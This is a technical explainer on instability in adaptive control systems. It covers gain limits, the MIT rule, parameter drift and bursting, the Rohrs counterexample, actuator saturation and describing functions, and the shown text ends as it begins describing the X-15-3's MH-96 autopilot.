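# Instability in learning control systems: how self-sustaining loops form, why they stop obeying commands, and how engineers detect and end them

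## How a learning controller works and how a command reaches the machine

A learning control system is a machine whose controller changes its own settings while it runs, based on what it measures. Engineers call the field adaptive control and have worked on it since the 1950s. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the motive to high-performance aircraft, which fly in such a wide range of conditions that fixed settings might have limited them to a small part of it.

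A learning controller adjusts itself from measurements, which adds a second feedback loop on top of the ordinary control loop, and feedback loops can oscillate or run away. Some of the resulting states persist after their cause is gone, and in some of them the operator's commands no longer change what the machine does. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviewed several adaptive methods whose faults went unnoticed at first and usually appeared as unexpected instabilities. He thought that practitioners who distrusted the technology had good reason to.

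### The ordinary loop

*Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) uses cruise control to name the parts of a control system. The driver sets a desired speed, which is the command (textbooks also say "reference"). A sensor measures the actual speed. The controller subtracts the actual speed from the desired speed to get the error, and turns the error into a throttle position. The throttle is the actuator, the part that acts physically. The car is the plant, the engineers' word for whatever the controller controls, which could also be a motor or a server. The slope of the road is a disturbance. When the road climbs, the car slows, the error grows, the controller opens the throttle, and the car speeds up. The sensor then measures the speed again and the loop repeats.

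A command acts on the plant indirectly. The controller subtracts the plant's measured output from the command and uses the difference to compute a signal for the actuator, the only part that physically acts on the plant. The command can lose its effect at any of these steps.

How strongly the controller reacts to a given error is its gain, and the gain decides whether the loop settles. A bare model is enough to show this. Let *x* be the error, and let the controller apply a correction of *k* times *x* at each step. If the plant carries out the correction in full before the next measurement, the new error is *x* − *kx*, or (1 − *k*)*x*. Starting from an error of 1:

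| Gain *k* | Each step multiplies the error by | Size of error after 10 steps | Size of error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

For any *k* between 0 and 2, the error dies out. When *k* is above 1, every correction overshoots, so the error alternates in sign. Each overshoot is smaller than the one before as long as *k* stays below 2, but at 2.1 each is a tenth larger. Raising *k* from 1.9 to 2.1 turns a loop that rings only for a while into one that multiplies its errors a hundredfold in fifty steps.

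Real plants respond with a lag, which changes the gain at which the loop becomes unstable but doesn't remove the limit. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) simulates a plant that consists of an integrator and two identical lags. Under ordinary linear feedback, the loop becomes unstable once the plant's gain exceeds 2. Partway through the simulation, that gain jumps from 1 to 5. A fixed controller that was safe before the jump makes the loop unstable after it, even though the controller's settings haven't changed, because stability depends on the product of the controller's gain and the plant's. An aircraft's gain changes constantly because its control surfaces have more effect at high speed in dense air. Honeywell designed an adaptive autopilot to cope with such changes, and one was in use on the X-15-3 rocket plane when it crashed in November 1967.

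### The second loop

In 1958 a group at MIT proposed a design that, according to Annaswamy and Fradkov, still underlies the whole field. An ordinary feedback loop runs inside an outer loop, which monitors how well the inner loop performs and adjusts the controller's settings accordingly. The formula for these adjustments is called the adaptation rule.

In a small example from Åström, the plant's output *y* obeys d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 0.5*u*, where *u* is what the controller sends to the actuator. The designer wants a quicker response, described by the reference model d*y*ₘ/d*t* = −2*y*ₘ + 2*u*꜀, where *u*꜀ is the command. The controller has two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, and computes *u* = θ₁*u*꜀ − θ₂*y*. With θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2, the plant behaves exactly like the model. But calculating those settings requires the plant's true coefficients, which the designer of an adaptive system does not have. So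 the outer loop feeds the command to the model as well as to the controller, compares the model's output with the plant's, and adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ in the direction that shrinks the difference. A constant γ sets how strongly it adjusts them, and Åström tries the values 0.2, 1 and 5. This γ is the gain of the second loop, and a designer can set it too high, just as with the gain of the first.

The two loops also share signals and interfere with each other. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum pointed out in 1960 that good control of an uncertain plant needs both probing (disturbing the plant to learn about it) and caution (leaving it steady). Too much probing spoils the control, but an overly cautious controller produces little data to learn from. Anderson adds that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. The learner gathers data under one controller and uses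 it to pick another. If the new controller lies outside that range, the change may introduce instability even though the model fitted all the data collected.

Three time scales matter in such a system: how fast the closed loop (controller and plant together) responds, how fast the learner can identify the plant, and how fast the plant drifts. In a comfortable design, the loop responds much faster than the learner identifies the plant, and the plant drifts much more slowly than either. Suppose the loop settles within a second, the learner needs a minute of data, and an aircraft takes an hour to change noticeably as it burns fuel. The learner can then measure the settled effect of each adjustment before making many more, and the aircraft has barely changed by the time the estimate is ready.

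A learner that adjusts every second starts to respond to the disturbance caused by its own last adjustment as if the plant itself had changed. If it adjusts only once an hour, its settings are always out of date for the aircraft. The usual advice is to keep the learning loop much slower than the control loop, and Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) gave a self-contained proof of a stability criterion for that slow case. But when a plant's gain suddenly jumps from 1 to 5, a slow learner keeps using the old settings during the very period when they are dangerous.

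### A learner that crosses the boundary

The bare model can also have a second loop, which adjusts the gain, *k*. Suppose small random disturbances, averaging 0.1 in size, keep hitting the loop, and a crude rule adds 0.01 times the size of the error to *k* at each step. The rule is sensible while *k* is below 1, because a higher gain removes errors faster.

The gain starts at *k* = 1 and at first climbs by about 0.001 a step. Later it climbs faster, because a loop near the boundary rings longer after each disturbance and the ringing counts as error. It passes 2 in fewer than a thousand steps. For most of that time, the loop appears from its output to be working. Then the errors begin to grow, which raises the gain even faster. Switching off the disturbances at this point does not help, because the loop now produces errors without them.

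Serious adaptation rules are better than this one, which cannot lower *k*. Even so, some adaptive systems run smoothly for a long time and then briefly become violently unstable. This happens often enough that engineers have a name for it, bursting.

### Self-sustaining, unstable, or only slow

A self-sustaining loop is a state that a system's own feedback maintains after the trigger is gone. Engineers can test for one by removing the trigger and waiting to see whether the state persists.

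Instability, a different property, means that small deviations from normal running grow. In linear equations they grow exponentially for ever, which is impossible in a physical machine. Jenkins (2011) explains in *Self-oscillation* that a linear instability shows that an oscillation can start, but that finding the steady cycle it ends in requires including nonlinear effects. For example, if *k* is fixed at 2.1 in the bare model and a cap of 1 unit per step is added to the correction, as in a real actuator, an error of 0.01 grows by a tenth per step for about forty steps. The correction then reaches its cap, and the error alternates between roughly +0.5 and −0.5 from then on. This is a limit cycle, an oscillation that keeps itself going at a steady size. Jenkins contrasts self-oscillation with resonance, in which an outside source sets the rhythm. A resonant vibration dies away when the source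 stops.

A system can also recover from small shocks but enter a self-sustaining state after a large one. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step while clients send 30. Client software repeats any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The backlog from a modest surge clears, but a bigger surge causes so many repeats that the backlog keeps growing after the clients return to 30 requests per step. Both the server and the clients work as intended, but the repeats lengthen the backlog, which delays answers and triggers more repeats.

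A slow system is easy to mistake for a stuck one. With spare capacity for 5 requests per step, a backlog of 500 takes 100 steps to clear even if no client ever repeats a request. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define the difference precisely by giving each component a number that is zero in its good states and positive in all others. If a system is only slow, every number eventually reaches zero and stays there once the surroundings return to normal. In what they call a metastable failure, the surroundings remain normal but the numbers never settle at zero, either because the system is jammed or because it oscillates. Operators can't watch a system forever to apply this definition, so in practice they have to know how long an ordinary recovery takes and become suspicious when it takes longer.

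### Four ways a command loses its effect

A self-sustaining loop can still respond to commands. The capped loop oscillates forever, but if the operator changes the command by ten units, the whole oscillation moves to the new value in about ten steps. Loss of command response is a separate condition in which changing the command no longer changes what the system does. It arises when something interrupts the route from the operator to the plant.

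A command can be interrupted at the last step if the actuator has reached its limit, which engineers call saturation. When a car on cruise control is already at full throttle on a steep hill, setting a higher speed increases the error, but the controller can't open the throttle any further. During saturation the measurements have no effect either, so the machine runs as if it had no feedback.

The controller's internal state can also outweigh the command. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, which helps them remove small offsets that would otherwise persist. On the same long hill, this total keeps growing. When the driver asks for a lower speed, the new error acts to close the throttle, but the stored total holds it open until the total has fallen. Learned settings are internal state too. In Åström's small case, the controller multiplies the command by θ₁, a number set by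 the second loop, before it reaches the plant. If learning drove θ₁ close to zero, the controller would still read every command correctly, but the commands would have almost no effect on the plant.

A command can also arrive intact but late. If the server handles 35 messages a step in order of arrival and 3,500 are waiting, an instruction that joins the queue waits 100 steps. In the overload described above, the wait keeps growing because repeats fill the queue and the server spends its capacity on requests it has already answered. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes this result for a single server, where the queues stay full and useful work stays near zero long after the original stress has gone. An operator who resends the instruction makes the queue longer.

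Finally, the command may be missing from what the controller reads. An industrial controller in manual mode does not use the set point until someone switches it back to automatic. Software that shortens a long conversation to fit a language model's input may cut the user's instruction, in which case waiting will not bring it into effect.

None of the four requires the system to have a motive for disobeying. From outside, all four look just like refusal, because the operator gives an order and the behaviour stays the same. Anyone claiming that a learning system resisted an instruction should first establish that the instruction arrived, that it carried some weight in the calculation, and that the actuator had room to move.

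### Learning in service and learning beforehand

Only some learning systems have the second loop while they operate. Åström distinguishes automatic tuning, in which a controller works out its settings on request, from adaptation, in which it adjusts them continuously using regular measurements. Gain scheduling lies between the two, with settings that follow a measured condition such as airspeed. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* describes scheduled settings as varying in a predetermined way, whereas an adaptive controller adjusts its own using information that arrives later. A schedule is a table filled in beforehand, so the controller's errors do not change it.

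Most neural networks in service belong with the tuned controllers, because their developers train them and then freeze the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before putting them to work. Examples are an ordinary language model, whose weights do not change while it answers, and a robot trained in simulation and shipped with fixed weights. A reinforcement learner, a program that improves by trial and reward, belongs with the adaptive autopilots if it keeps updating itself on the data it collects at work.

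Freezing a controller removes the second loop but leaves the first. The controller's gain can still be too high for the plant, its actuator can still reach a limit, and if it has a memory, its earlier outputs can still return as inputs. But it cannot move its own *k* from 1.9 to 2.1. If a company retrains a frozen model every few weeks on records of its own behavior, the second loop returns on a slower time scale, and part of it runs through the company's staff.

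## How the adaptation rule can destabilise the loop it tunes

The 1958 MIT design uses a form of gradient descent, now called the MIT rule, to adjust its settings in the direction that reduces the squared error against the reference model. The rule can drive a stable plant into a growing oscillation, depending on how large a command the operator gives. Anderson put the rule's "unpredictable failure" first in his review of the failures of adaptive control.

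### The MIT rule and the size of the command

Take a plant that the designer knows completely except for one number, its gain *k*ₚ:

*y*″ + *ay*′ + *by* = *k*ₚ*u*

Engineers write this plant as *k*ₚ/(*s*² + *as* + *b*), where *s* stands for differentiation with respect to time. The reference model is the same equation with a known gain *k*ₘ in place of *k*ₚ. The controller multiplies a constant command *R* by a single adjustable setting θ, so *u* = θ*R*. The learner has to find the right value of θ, which is *k*ₘ/*k*ₚ.

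Let *e* be the plant's output minus the model's. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*e*″ + *ae*′ + *be* = (*k*ₚθ − *k*ₘ)*R*

Gradient descent needs to know how strongly *e* depends on θ. That sensitivity is proportional to the model's output, which settles at *k*ₘ*R*/*b* under a constant command. With the fixed factors folded into one constant *g*, the adaptation gain, the rule becomes

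dθ/d*t* = −*g k*ₘ*R e*

Differentiating the error equation once and substituting the rule for dθ/d*t* leaves an equation in *e* alone:

*e*‴ + *ae*″ + *be*′ + *g k*ₘ*k*ₚ*R*² *e* = 0

At the edge of stability, the error oscillates with constant amplitude, so we can write *e* = sin ω*t*. The cosine terms cancel only if ω² = *b*, and the sine terms cancel only if *g k*ₘ*k*ₚ*R*² = *a*ω² = *ab*. The oscillation therefore grows whenever *g k*ₘ*k*ₚ*R*² is greater than *ab*.

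The command enters this condition squared because it acts twice, once in the adaptation rule and once when it multiplies θ on its way to the plant. Doubling *R* quadruples the gain of the learning loop. With *a*, *b*, *k*ₘ and *k*ₚ all equal to 1 and *g* = 0.1, the limit lies at *R* ≈ 3.16:

| Command *R* | Gain of the learning loop | Factor by which an oscillation changes in one cycle |
|---|---|---|
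| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.93 |

In tests with commands up to 3, this system rings but settles. At 4, the error nearly doubles with every cycle. A smaller *g* allows larger commands, but no fixed *g* is safe for every command.

The controller in this example doesn't use *y* to compute *u*, so without learning there would be no feedback loop to go unstable. The instability comes from the plant's lag. The rule adjusts θ as if the present error resulted from the present θ, but the error results from earlier values, so θ overshoots *k*ₘ/*k*ₚ and has to reverse.

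### Parameter drift

A learner can also have too little information when the command is steady and modest. In the plant d*y*/d*t* + *cy* = *bu*, d*y*/d*t* is zero once everything has settled, so the measurements satisfy *cy* = *bu*. If *b* and *c* are both unknown, these measurements determine only the ratio *b*/*c*. If the true values are *b* = *c* = 1, the estimates (1, 1), (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) all fit the data perfectly.

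The controller needs both numbers. Suppose that the designer wants the output to approach the command *r* at a rate *d*, so that d*y*/d*t* = −*d*(*y* − *r*). Using the estimates *b̂* and *ĉ*, the controller computes

*u* = [*ĉy* − *d*(*y* − *r*)]/*b̂*

With this *u*, the real plant obeys

d*y*/d*t* = (*bĉ*/*b̂* − *c*)*y* − (*bd*/*b̂*)(*y* − *r*)

When the estimates have the right ratio, the first bracket is zero. What remains is a loop with its pole at −*bd*/*b̂*. A pole is the rate at which a deviation grows or shrinks: with a pole at *p*, a deviation changes as e^(*pt*). For *b* = *c* = 1 and *d* = 2:

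| Estimate *b̂* | Closed-loop pole | A deviation of 0.001 after 0.3 time units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | −20 | 0.000002 |
| −0.1 | +20 | 0.4 |

In all three cases, the output stays exactly on the command as long as nothing disturbs it, so the output of a settled loop doesn't show which row applies.

Small disturbances keep shifting the estimates. If a shift changes their ratio, the estimates stop fitting the data and the adaptation rule corrects them. If a shift moves *b̂* and *ĉ* along the line of constant ratio, there is no error to correct, so these shifts accumulate. This slow movement in directions that the data do not constrain is called parameter drift. If *b̂* drifted from 0.1 to −0.1, it would pass through zero, where the control law divides by zero. In a real machine, problems start before that point, because the feedback strengthens as *b̂* shrinks, and strong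 feedback excites the unmodelled dynamics, the fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out.

### Bursting

Once the pole is at +20, any small deviation grows rapidly. This growth also provides the missing information, because d*y*/d*t* is no longer zero while *y* is changing, and measurements at two moments give two independent equations for the two unknowns. The estimates return to near (1, 1), the pole returns to about −2, and the output settles. The measurements then determine only the ratio again, and the drift resumes. Engineers call this cycle bursting.

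Annaswamy and Fradkov trace reports of such bursts to 1977 and 1981. They attribute the bursts to disturbances combined with too little variety in the signals, and they expect the same behaviour in any system that identifies a plant and controls it at the same time.

The formal requirement for enough variety is persistent excitation. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here (*u*, −*y*). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length *T* and a constant α > 0 such that, for every starting time *t*,

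∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ α*I*, integrated from *t* to *t* + *T*

where *I* is the identity matrix. In other words, for any direction *v* of length 1 in the space of parameters, the integral of (*v*·φ)² over every window must reach at least α. A constant command fails. In the direction proportional to (*y*, *u*), the product *v*·φ is *yu* − *uy*, which is zero however long the window. That direction is the line along which the estimates drift.

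Tsakalis (1997) proved in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that, for a wide class of learners, an arbitrarily small disturbance can cause bursts whose size does not shrink with the disturbance. In the case the proof constructs, the plant first receives a weak but varied signal, while a disturbance makes it behave as if it had different parameters. Because the signal is weak, a tiny disturbance is enough. The learner converges on these wrong parameters, as any good learner would, because they fit everything it has measured. When a strong signal then arrives, the parameter error causes a sudden burst. The size of the burst depends on the strength of that signal and on how far from the true parameters the designer allows the estimates to move.

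Tsakalis simulated a case with the plant d*y*/d*t* = *u* + *d*, where *d* is a disturbance no larger than 0.5. For 85 time units the command was weak and the disturbance equalled −5*y*, so the plant appeared to damp itself strongly. The learner compensated by moving towards a feedback of +4*y*. The disturbance then vanished for 15 units, and the feedback, now near +4*y*, made the loop unstable until the learner corrected it. These bursts of instability recurred as the two phases alternated. A weaker disturbance would produce similar bursts after a longer drift phase.

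Tsakalis also showed that the estimates can become wrong without changing. If the plant changes while the signals are uninformative, the estimates stay the same and no longer match the plant. The error appears when the signals next grow.

Bursts can occur without a varying disturbance. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström reduced the phenomenon to two equations. The plant is *y*(*t* + 1) = θ₀*y*(*t*) + *a* + *u*(*t*), and the model omits the constant *a*. The controller applies *u* = −θ̂*y* + *y*₀, where *y*₀ is the command and θ̂ is the estimate of θ₀. At equilibrium the output equals *y*₀, but θ̂ is wrong by *a*/*y*₀ because it has absorbed the missing constant. Each step then multiplies any deviation from *y*₀ by roughly −*a*/*y*₀. With Åström's settings and a command of 1, a standard stability calculation shows that the equilibrium becomes unstable when *a* exceeds about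 0.95.

Past that limit, the bursts recur. During a burst, *y* is large, so *a* matters little by comparison and the estimator finds something close to the true θ₀, which calms the loop. As *y* settles, the estimator can no longer separate *a* from θ₀*y*, and the estimate drifts back to its unstable value, starting another burst. Nothing outside the system changes during this cycle, so it is a self-sustaining loop in the strict sense. Reducing the command makes the problem worse, the opposite of its effect under the MIT rule. At a command of 0.5, the limit on *a* falls to about 0.48.

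Åström also describes a random version, in which the adaptation rule passes sensor noise into the controller's settings, making the loop's coefficients fluctuate. In his simplest model, the average deviation always decays at rate 1, but the variance becomes infinite once the noise in the coefficient is strong enough. The deviation in such a loop is small most of the time but on rare occasions becomes very large.

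### The Rohrs counterexample

Drift becomes more dangerous when it moves the controller's gain into the range where unmodelled dynamics matter. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that all the main adaptive algorithms of the day had this fault. Researchers had proved those algorithms stable only a few years earlier, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (the number of poles minus the number of zeros, or loosely the number of lags in series between input and output). Every physical plant has some fast lag that the designer has left out, so the assumption never holds exactly.

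The adaptation rule multiplies the error *e* by a measured signal *w* and integrates the product to obtain a setting. The controller then multiplies the setting by *w* again to obtain part of its output. Suppose that *e* = *A* sin ω*t* and *w* = *B* + *C* sin ω*t*. Their product contains *AC* sin² ω*t*, which averages *AC*/2, so the setting grows as *ACt*/2, without limit, although both *e* and *w* stay bounded. Multiplying the setting by *w* gives a result that includes a sinusoid of amplitude *AC*²*t*/2, which also grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues call the mappings from error to setting and from error to control signal infinite-gain operators, because no fixed number bounds the ratio of output to input.

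They derive two routes to instability from this. The first depends on phase. Ordinarily the growing sinusoid returns through the plant with a sign that opposes the error, but at a frequency where the plant and its feedback together lag by half a cycle, the sign is reversed and the sinusoid reinforces the error. A sinusoidal command or disturbance at that frequency is enough to start this. The second route needs only a persistent disturbance that keeps *e* and *w* correlated. The disturbance can have any frequency or none. The settings then drift until the feedback is too strong for the unmodelled dynamics.

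To test both routes, the authors simulated the plant

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229)

The designer's model contains only the first factor. The second factor is a pair of well-damped lags whose effects die out about fifteen times faster than those of the first. The reference model is 3/(*s* + 3), and the controller computes *u* = *k*ᵣ*r* + *k*ᵧ*y* from the command *r* and the measured output *y*. The settings start at *k*ᵣ = 1.14 and *k*ᵧ = −0.65, where the loop is stable, and both adaptation gains are 1.

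| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Length of the plotted run (seconds) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | none | 20 | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | none | 20 | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | 72 | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | 560 | output seems to settle, *k*ᵧ drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | 1,120 | output settles for a long time, *k*ᵧ drifts, then unstable |

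This plant lags by half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second. In the first run, the system became unstable while its settings were still well inside the range that is safe according to linear analysis. When the fast lags were less well damped, a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8*t* destabilised the loop about as quickly as 0.5 sin 8*t* had before.

The last run in the table is simple enough to check by hand. The command is zero, so the model's output is zero and the error equals the measured output *z*. The adaptation rule for *k*ᵧ reduces to d*k*ᵧ/d*t* = −*z*², which is never positive, so the feedback can only get stronger. The measurement has a constant offset of 3, so *z* settles at 3/(1 − 2*k*ᵧ) and never reaches zero. A fixed controller on this plant becomes unstable once *k*ᵧ passes about −17. Integrating the rule from −0.65 to −17 gives roughly 800 seconds, which fits the length of the published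 plot. Over that time *z* falls from 1.3 to below 0.1, so the measured output appears to improve steadily until the failure.

The drift rate depends on the square of the disturbance, so Rohrs and colleagues report that the time to instability is inversely proportional to that square. An earlier version of their work, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), reports the same constant-disturbance experiment with a disturbance of 0.000003. By the square law, that run would have taken about 25 million years to become unstable, so the magnitudes printed in 1982 look like an error, and those in the journal version are the ones to rely on.

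The conclusion also softened between the two versions. The 1982 paper concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The 1985 paper accepted them where a known stable backup controller, or another safeguard, could guarantee stability.

### The dispute over what it proved

In a commentary printed directly after the 1985 paper, Åström accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain did not fully explain them. He blamed the command. A constant command can determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two, so the settings could drift along a curve until the unmodelled dynamics destabilised the loop. A sinusoidal command can determine both, and the problem disappears if the sinusoid is slow enough, and large enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency inputs. Where the designer cannot choose the command, Åström's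 advice, which he summed up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data", was to monitor the excitation and, when it is too low, add a test signal or switch the adaptation off.

Anderson later said the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", and treated it as one of several failures that have an explanation and a remedy.

Åström's account is more useful for the drifting runs because it traces them to the same shortage of information that lets *b̂* and *ĉ* drift together, which helps a designer predict when drift will occur. But excitation does not guarantee stability. The sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second that destabilised the first run satisfies the usual definition of persistent excitation for two parameters. Rohrs and colleagues had already warned against treating excitation as a "panacea", adding that even with proper excitation, a system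 may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

Kokotovic and colleagues derived an exact criterion for how signal frequency affects stability when adaptation is slow. It adds up the signal energy at each frequency, weighted by the real part of the loop's response there. That real part is positive where the loop lags by less than a quarter of a cycle. In a plant like this one, it is negative at the higher frequencies where the loop lags by more. The adaptation is stable if the total is positive, but if the negative part dominates, the settings drift away, even with persistently exciting signals and an arbitrarily small adaptation gain. This qualifies the usual advice to keep the learning loop slow, because slower adaptation delays this drift but does not prevent it.

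For the Rohrs plant at its starting settings, the lag exceeds a quarter of a cycle above about 4.1 radians per second. The run at 8 radians per second still stayed bounded for its 20 seconds. The criterion applies to slow adaptation near a settled solution, whereas that run had large signals and fast adaptation, so the results do not conflict.

### Learning across repetitions

Some machines, such as factory robots, repeat one short task many times. Iterative learning control uses the error from each trial to improve the next. It might seem safer, since every trial ends after a few seconds and the machine starts afresh. Altın and Barton, in *Rohrs' Example Revisited*, tested this with the same plant, reference model and starting settings as Rohrs and colleagues, in trials of 5 seconds. Their learner keeps a separate value of each setting for every moment of the trial and updates it by

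θₖ(*t*) = θₖ₋₁(*t*) + ΓΩₖ(*t*)*e*ₖ(*t*)

where *k* numbers the trials, Γ is the adaptation gain and Ω holds the measured signals. A sum over trials has replaced the integral over time, and it can grow without limit in the same way.

Without the unmodelled lags, the learner tracked a sinusoidal command increasingly well. With them, the error fell for two trials and then rose. By the eighth trial it was larger than at the start, and the simulation broke down on the ninth. With a command of zero and a constant load disturbance, the error fell for nine trials before rising. With a small command of 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.01 sin 8*t*, it fell for about 25 trials before rising. Only a slower disturbance, 0.1 sin 4*t*, left the learning stable over the 100 trials shown.

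The most telling case is a constant command of 1, which an ordinary adaptive controller handles very well on this plant. The iterative learner improved on that for three trials and then made the error grow without limit. The sudden step at the start of the command contains fast components, and the learner could remove the small error they left only by learning a response at frequencies where its model was wrong. A few trials of falling error are poor evidence that such a system will remain stable. The error began to grow within ten trials in every failure except the last trial-by-trial runs with small signals, where it began to grow later.

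### Recent results

Research from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the conditions under which these failures occur. For example, *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* covers a special class of plants.

For that class, the 2025 paper shows that a controller that has a single adjustable gain and stops adapting when the error is small prevents drift, however large the disturbance. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) also found no drift in simulations of a related controller under a persistent disturbance of 2 sin *t*. Drift still occurs in practice, and *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) is about preventing it by ending the adaptation.

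Other authors have tried to weaken the demand for excitation, a demand that conflicts with the caution Feldbaum asked for. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that many adaptive controllers have strong tracking guarantees without persistent excitation. Accurate parameter estimates typically do require it. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) replaces persistent excitation with a condition on recorded data that implies only finite excitation, meaning that the signals must vary enough during one window of time instead of every window.

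*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear plants as long as the unmodelled dynamics, measured relative to the size of the signals, stay below a threshold. The paper applies this result to controllers that model the plant with a neural network. A deeper or wider network may leave less of the plant unmodelled, but it can also lower the threshold, so a better fit does not necessarily make the loop safer.

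For some classes of plants, no adaptation rule can stabilise every plant in the class. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) proves this for plants whose response grows as an unknown power of their state. The proof uses pairs of parameter values that give the same response at the state just visited but different responses at the next one. Whatever the controller does, at least one value in each pair sends the state further out. The proof combines these choices into one fixed plant and one fixed sequence of disturbances that make the state grow without bound.

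## Actuator limits, self-sustained oscillation and the X-15-3

Once an oscillation has grown to the actuator's limits and settled into a limit cycle, it may use the actuator's full capacity, leaving none for the operator's commands.

### A loop that stops following its command

Take the bare model again, this time with a gain of 4 and a cap of 1 on each correction. The state is *x* and the command is *r*:

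*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*, with *u* = 4(*r* − *x*) limited to between −1 and 1

Suppose the command is 0 and *x* starts at 0.5. The controller requests a correction of −2, the actuator delivers −1, and *x* becomes −0.5. The controller then requests +2, the actuator delivers +1, and *x* returns to 0.5. Other commands change the requests:

| Command *r* | Requested at *x* = 0.5 | Delivered | Requested at *x* = −0.5 | Delivered |
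|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 1 |

Any command between −0.25 and 0.25 leaves every actuator movement unchanged. The controller's requests still depend on the command, but the cap limits them to the same movements.

A command of 0.3 moves the oscillation to between −0.3 and 0.7, where it locks again. Setting the command back to 0 then does nothing, because the band of commands that have no effect has also moved and now runs from −0.05 to 0.45. Large changes of command still move the whole oscillation, so the operator loses fine control first.

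For any gain *k* above 2, an oscillation between −0.5 and 0.5 is unaffected by commands within 0.5 − 1/*k* of zero. This limit is about 0.02 at a gain of 2.1, 0.25 at 4, and 0.4 at 10, so a learner that responds to poor tracking by raising the gain widens the range of commands that have no effect. Lowering the gain to 1 ends the oscillation in one step, so someone who can change the gain can still stop a loop that no longer follows its command.

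### Describing functions

When *x* alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, the actuator delivers a correction of 1 for an error of 0.5, so the effective gain is 2 instead of 4. At a gain of 2, errors in the bare model neither grow nor shrink. Describing-function analysis applies the same idea to loops with lags. It replaces the limiter with an effective gain that depends on the size of the oscillation, then solves for the size at which the oscillation sustains itself.

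To find the effective gain, feed a sine wave of amplitude *A* into the limiter. The output is a sine wave with its tops cut off. Keep only the part of it at the original frequency and divide that part's amplitude by *A*. For a limiter that passes signals between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything beyond, the result for *A* above 1 is

*N*(*A*) = (2/π)[arcsin(1/*A*) + (1/*A*)√(1 − 1/*A*²)]

A small signal added to the sine wave gets through only while the total is within the limits. Its effective gain is the fraction of each cycle that the sine wave spends within them, (2/π)arcsin(1/*A*).

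| Amplitude *A* | Effective gain for the oscillation | Effective gain for a small signal added to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A loop's critical gain is the gain at which it just begins to sustain an oscillation. At twice that gain, the oscillation grows until the limiter has halved the loop's effective gain, which happens at an amplitude of about 2.5. A larger oscillation would lower the effective gain further and shrink, while a smaller one would grow, so the oscillation settles at that size. A small, slow command added to the oscillation then acts on the plant at about a quarter of its normal strength.

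The last column also applies when the large signal is the slow one. A large, slow command passing through a limiter weakens any small, fast oscillation alongside it, and a constant signal beyond the limit removes the oscillation. This matters for a controller that relies on measuring such an oscillation, as the X-15-3's did.

A limit on an actuator's speed also adds delay. When a sine-wave command changes faster than the actuator can move, the actuator traces a triangle wave that can lag the command by up to a quarter of a cycle. This extra lag lowers the gain at which the loop oscillates. Some loops with a speed limit therefore settle after a small disturbance but enter a limit cycle after a large one, even with the same settings.

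The method is approximate because it ignores every frequency except one, which works well when the plant filters out the rest. It also assumes that the controller's settings stay fixed during the oscillation, so for an adaptive controller it is reliable only if the gain changes slowly compared with the oscillation.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is too little air for tail surfaces to work, and return to dense air minutes later. In two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the control system's gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted its gains automatically. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights of the X-15-3, the first in December 1961.

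The MH-96 turned the position of the pilot's stick into a desired rate of rotation, smoothed by a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It subtracted the measured rate from the desired rate and multiplied the difference by a gain to move the tail surfaces. With a high enough gain, the aircraft would respond to the stick the same way at any speed and altitude. But the highest safe gain depended on how strongly the surfaces turned the aircraft, which changed throughout the flight.

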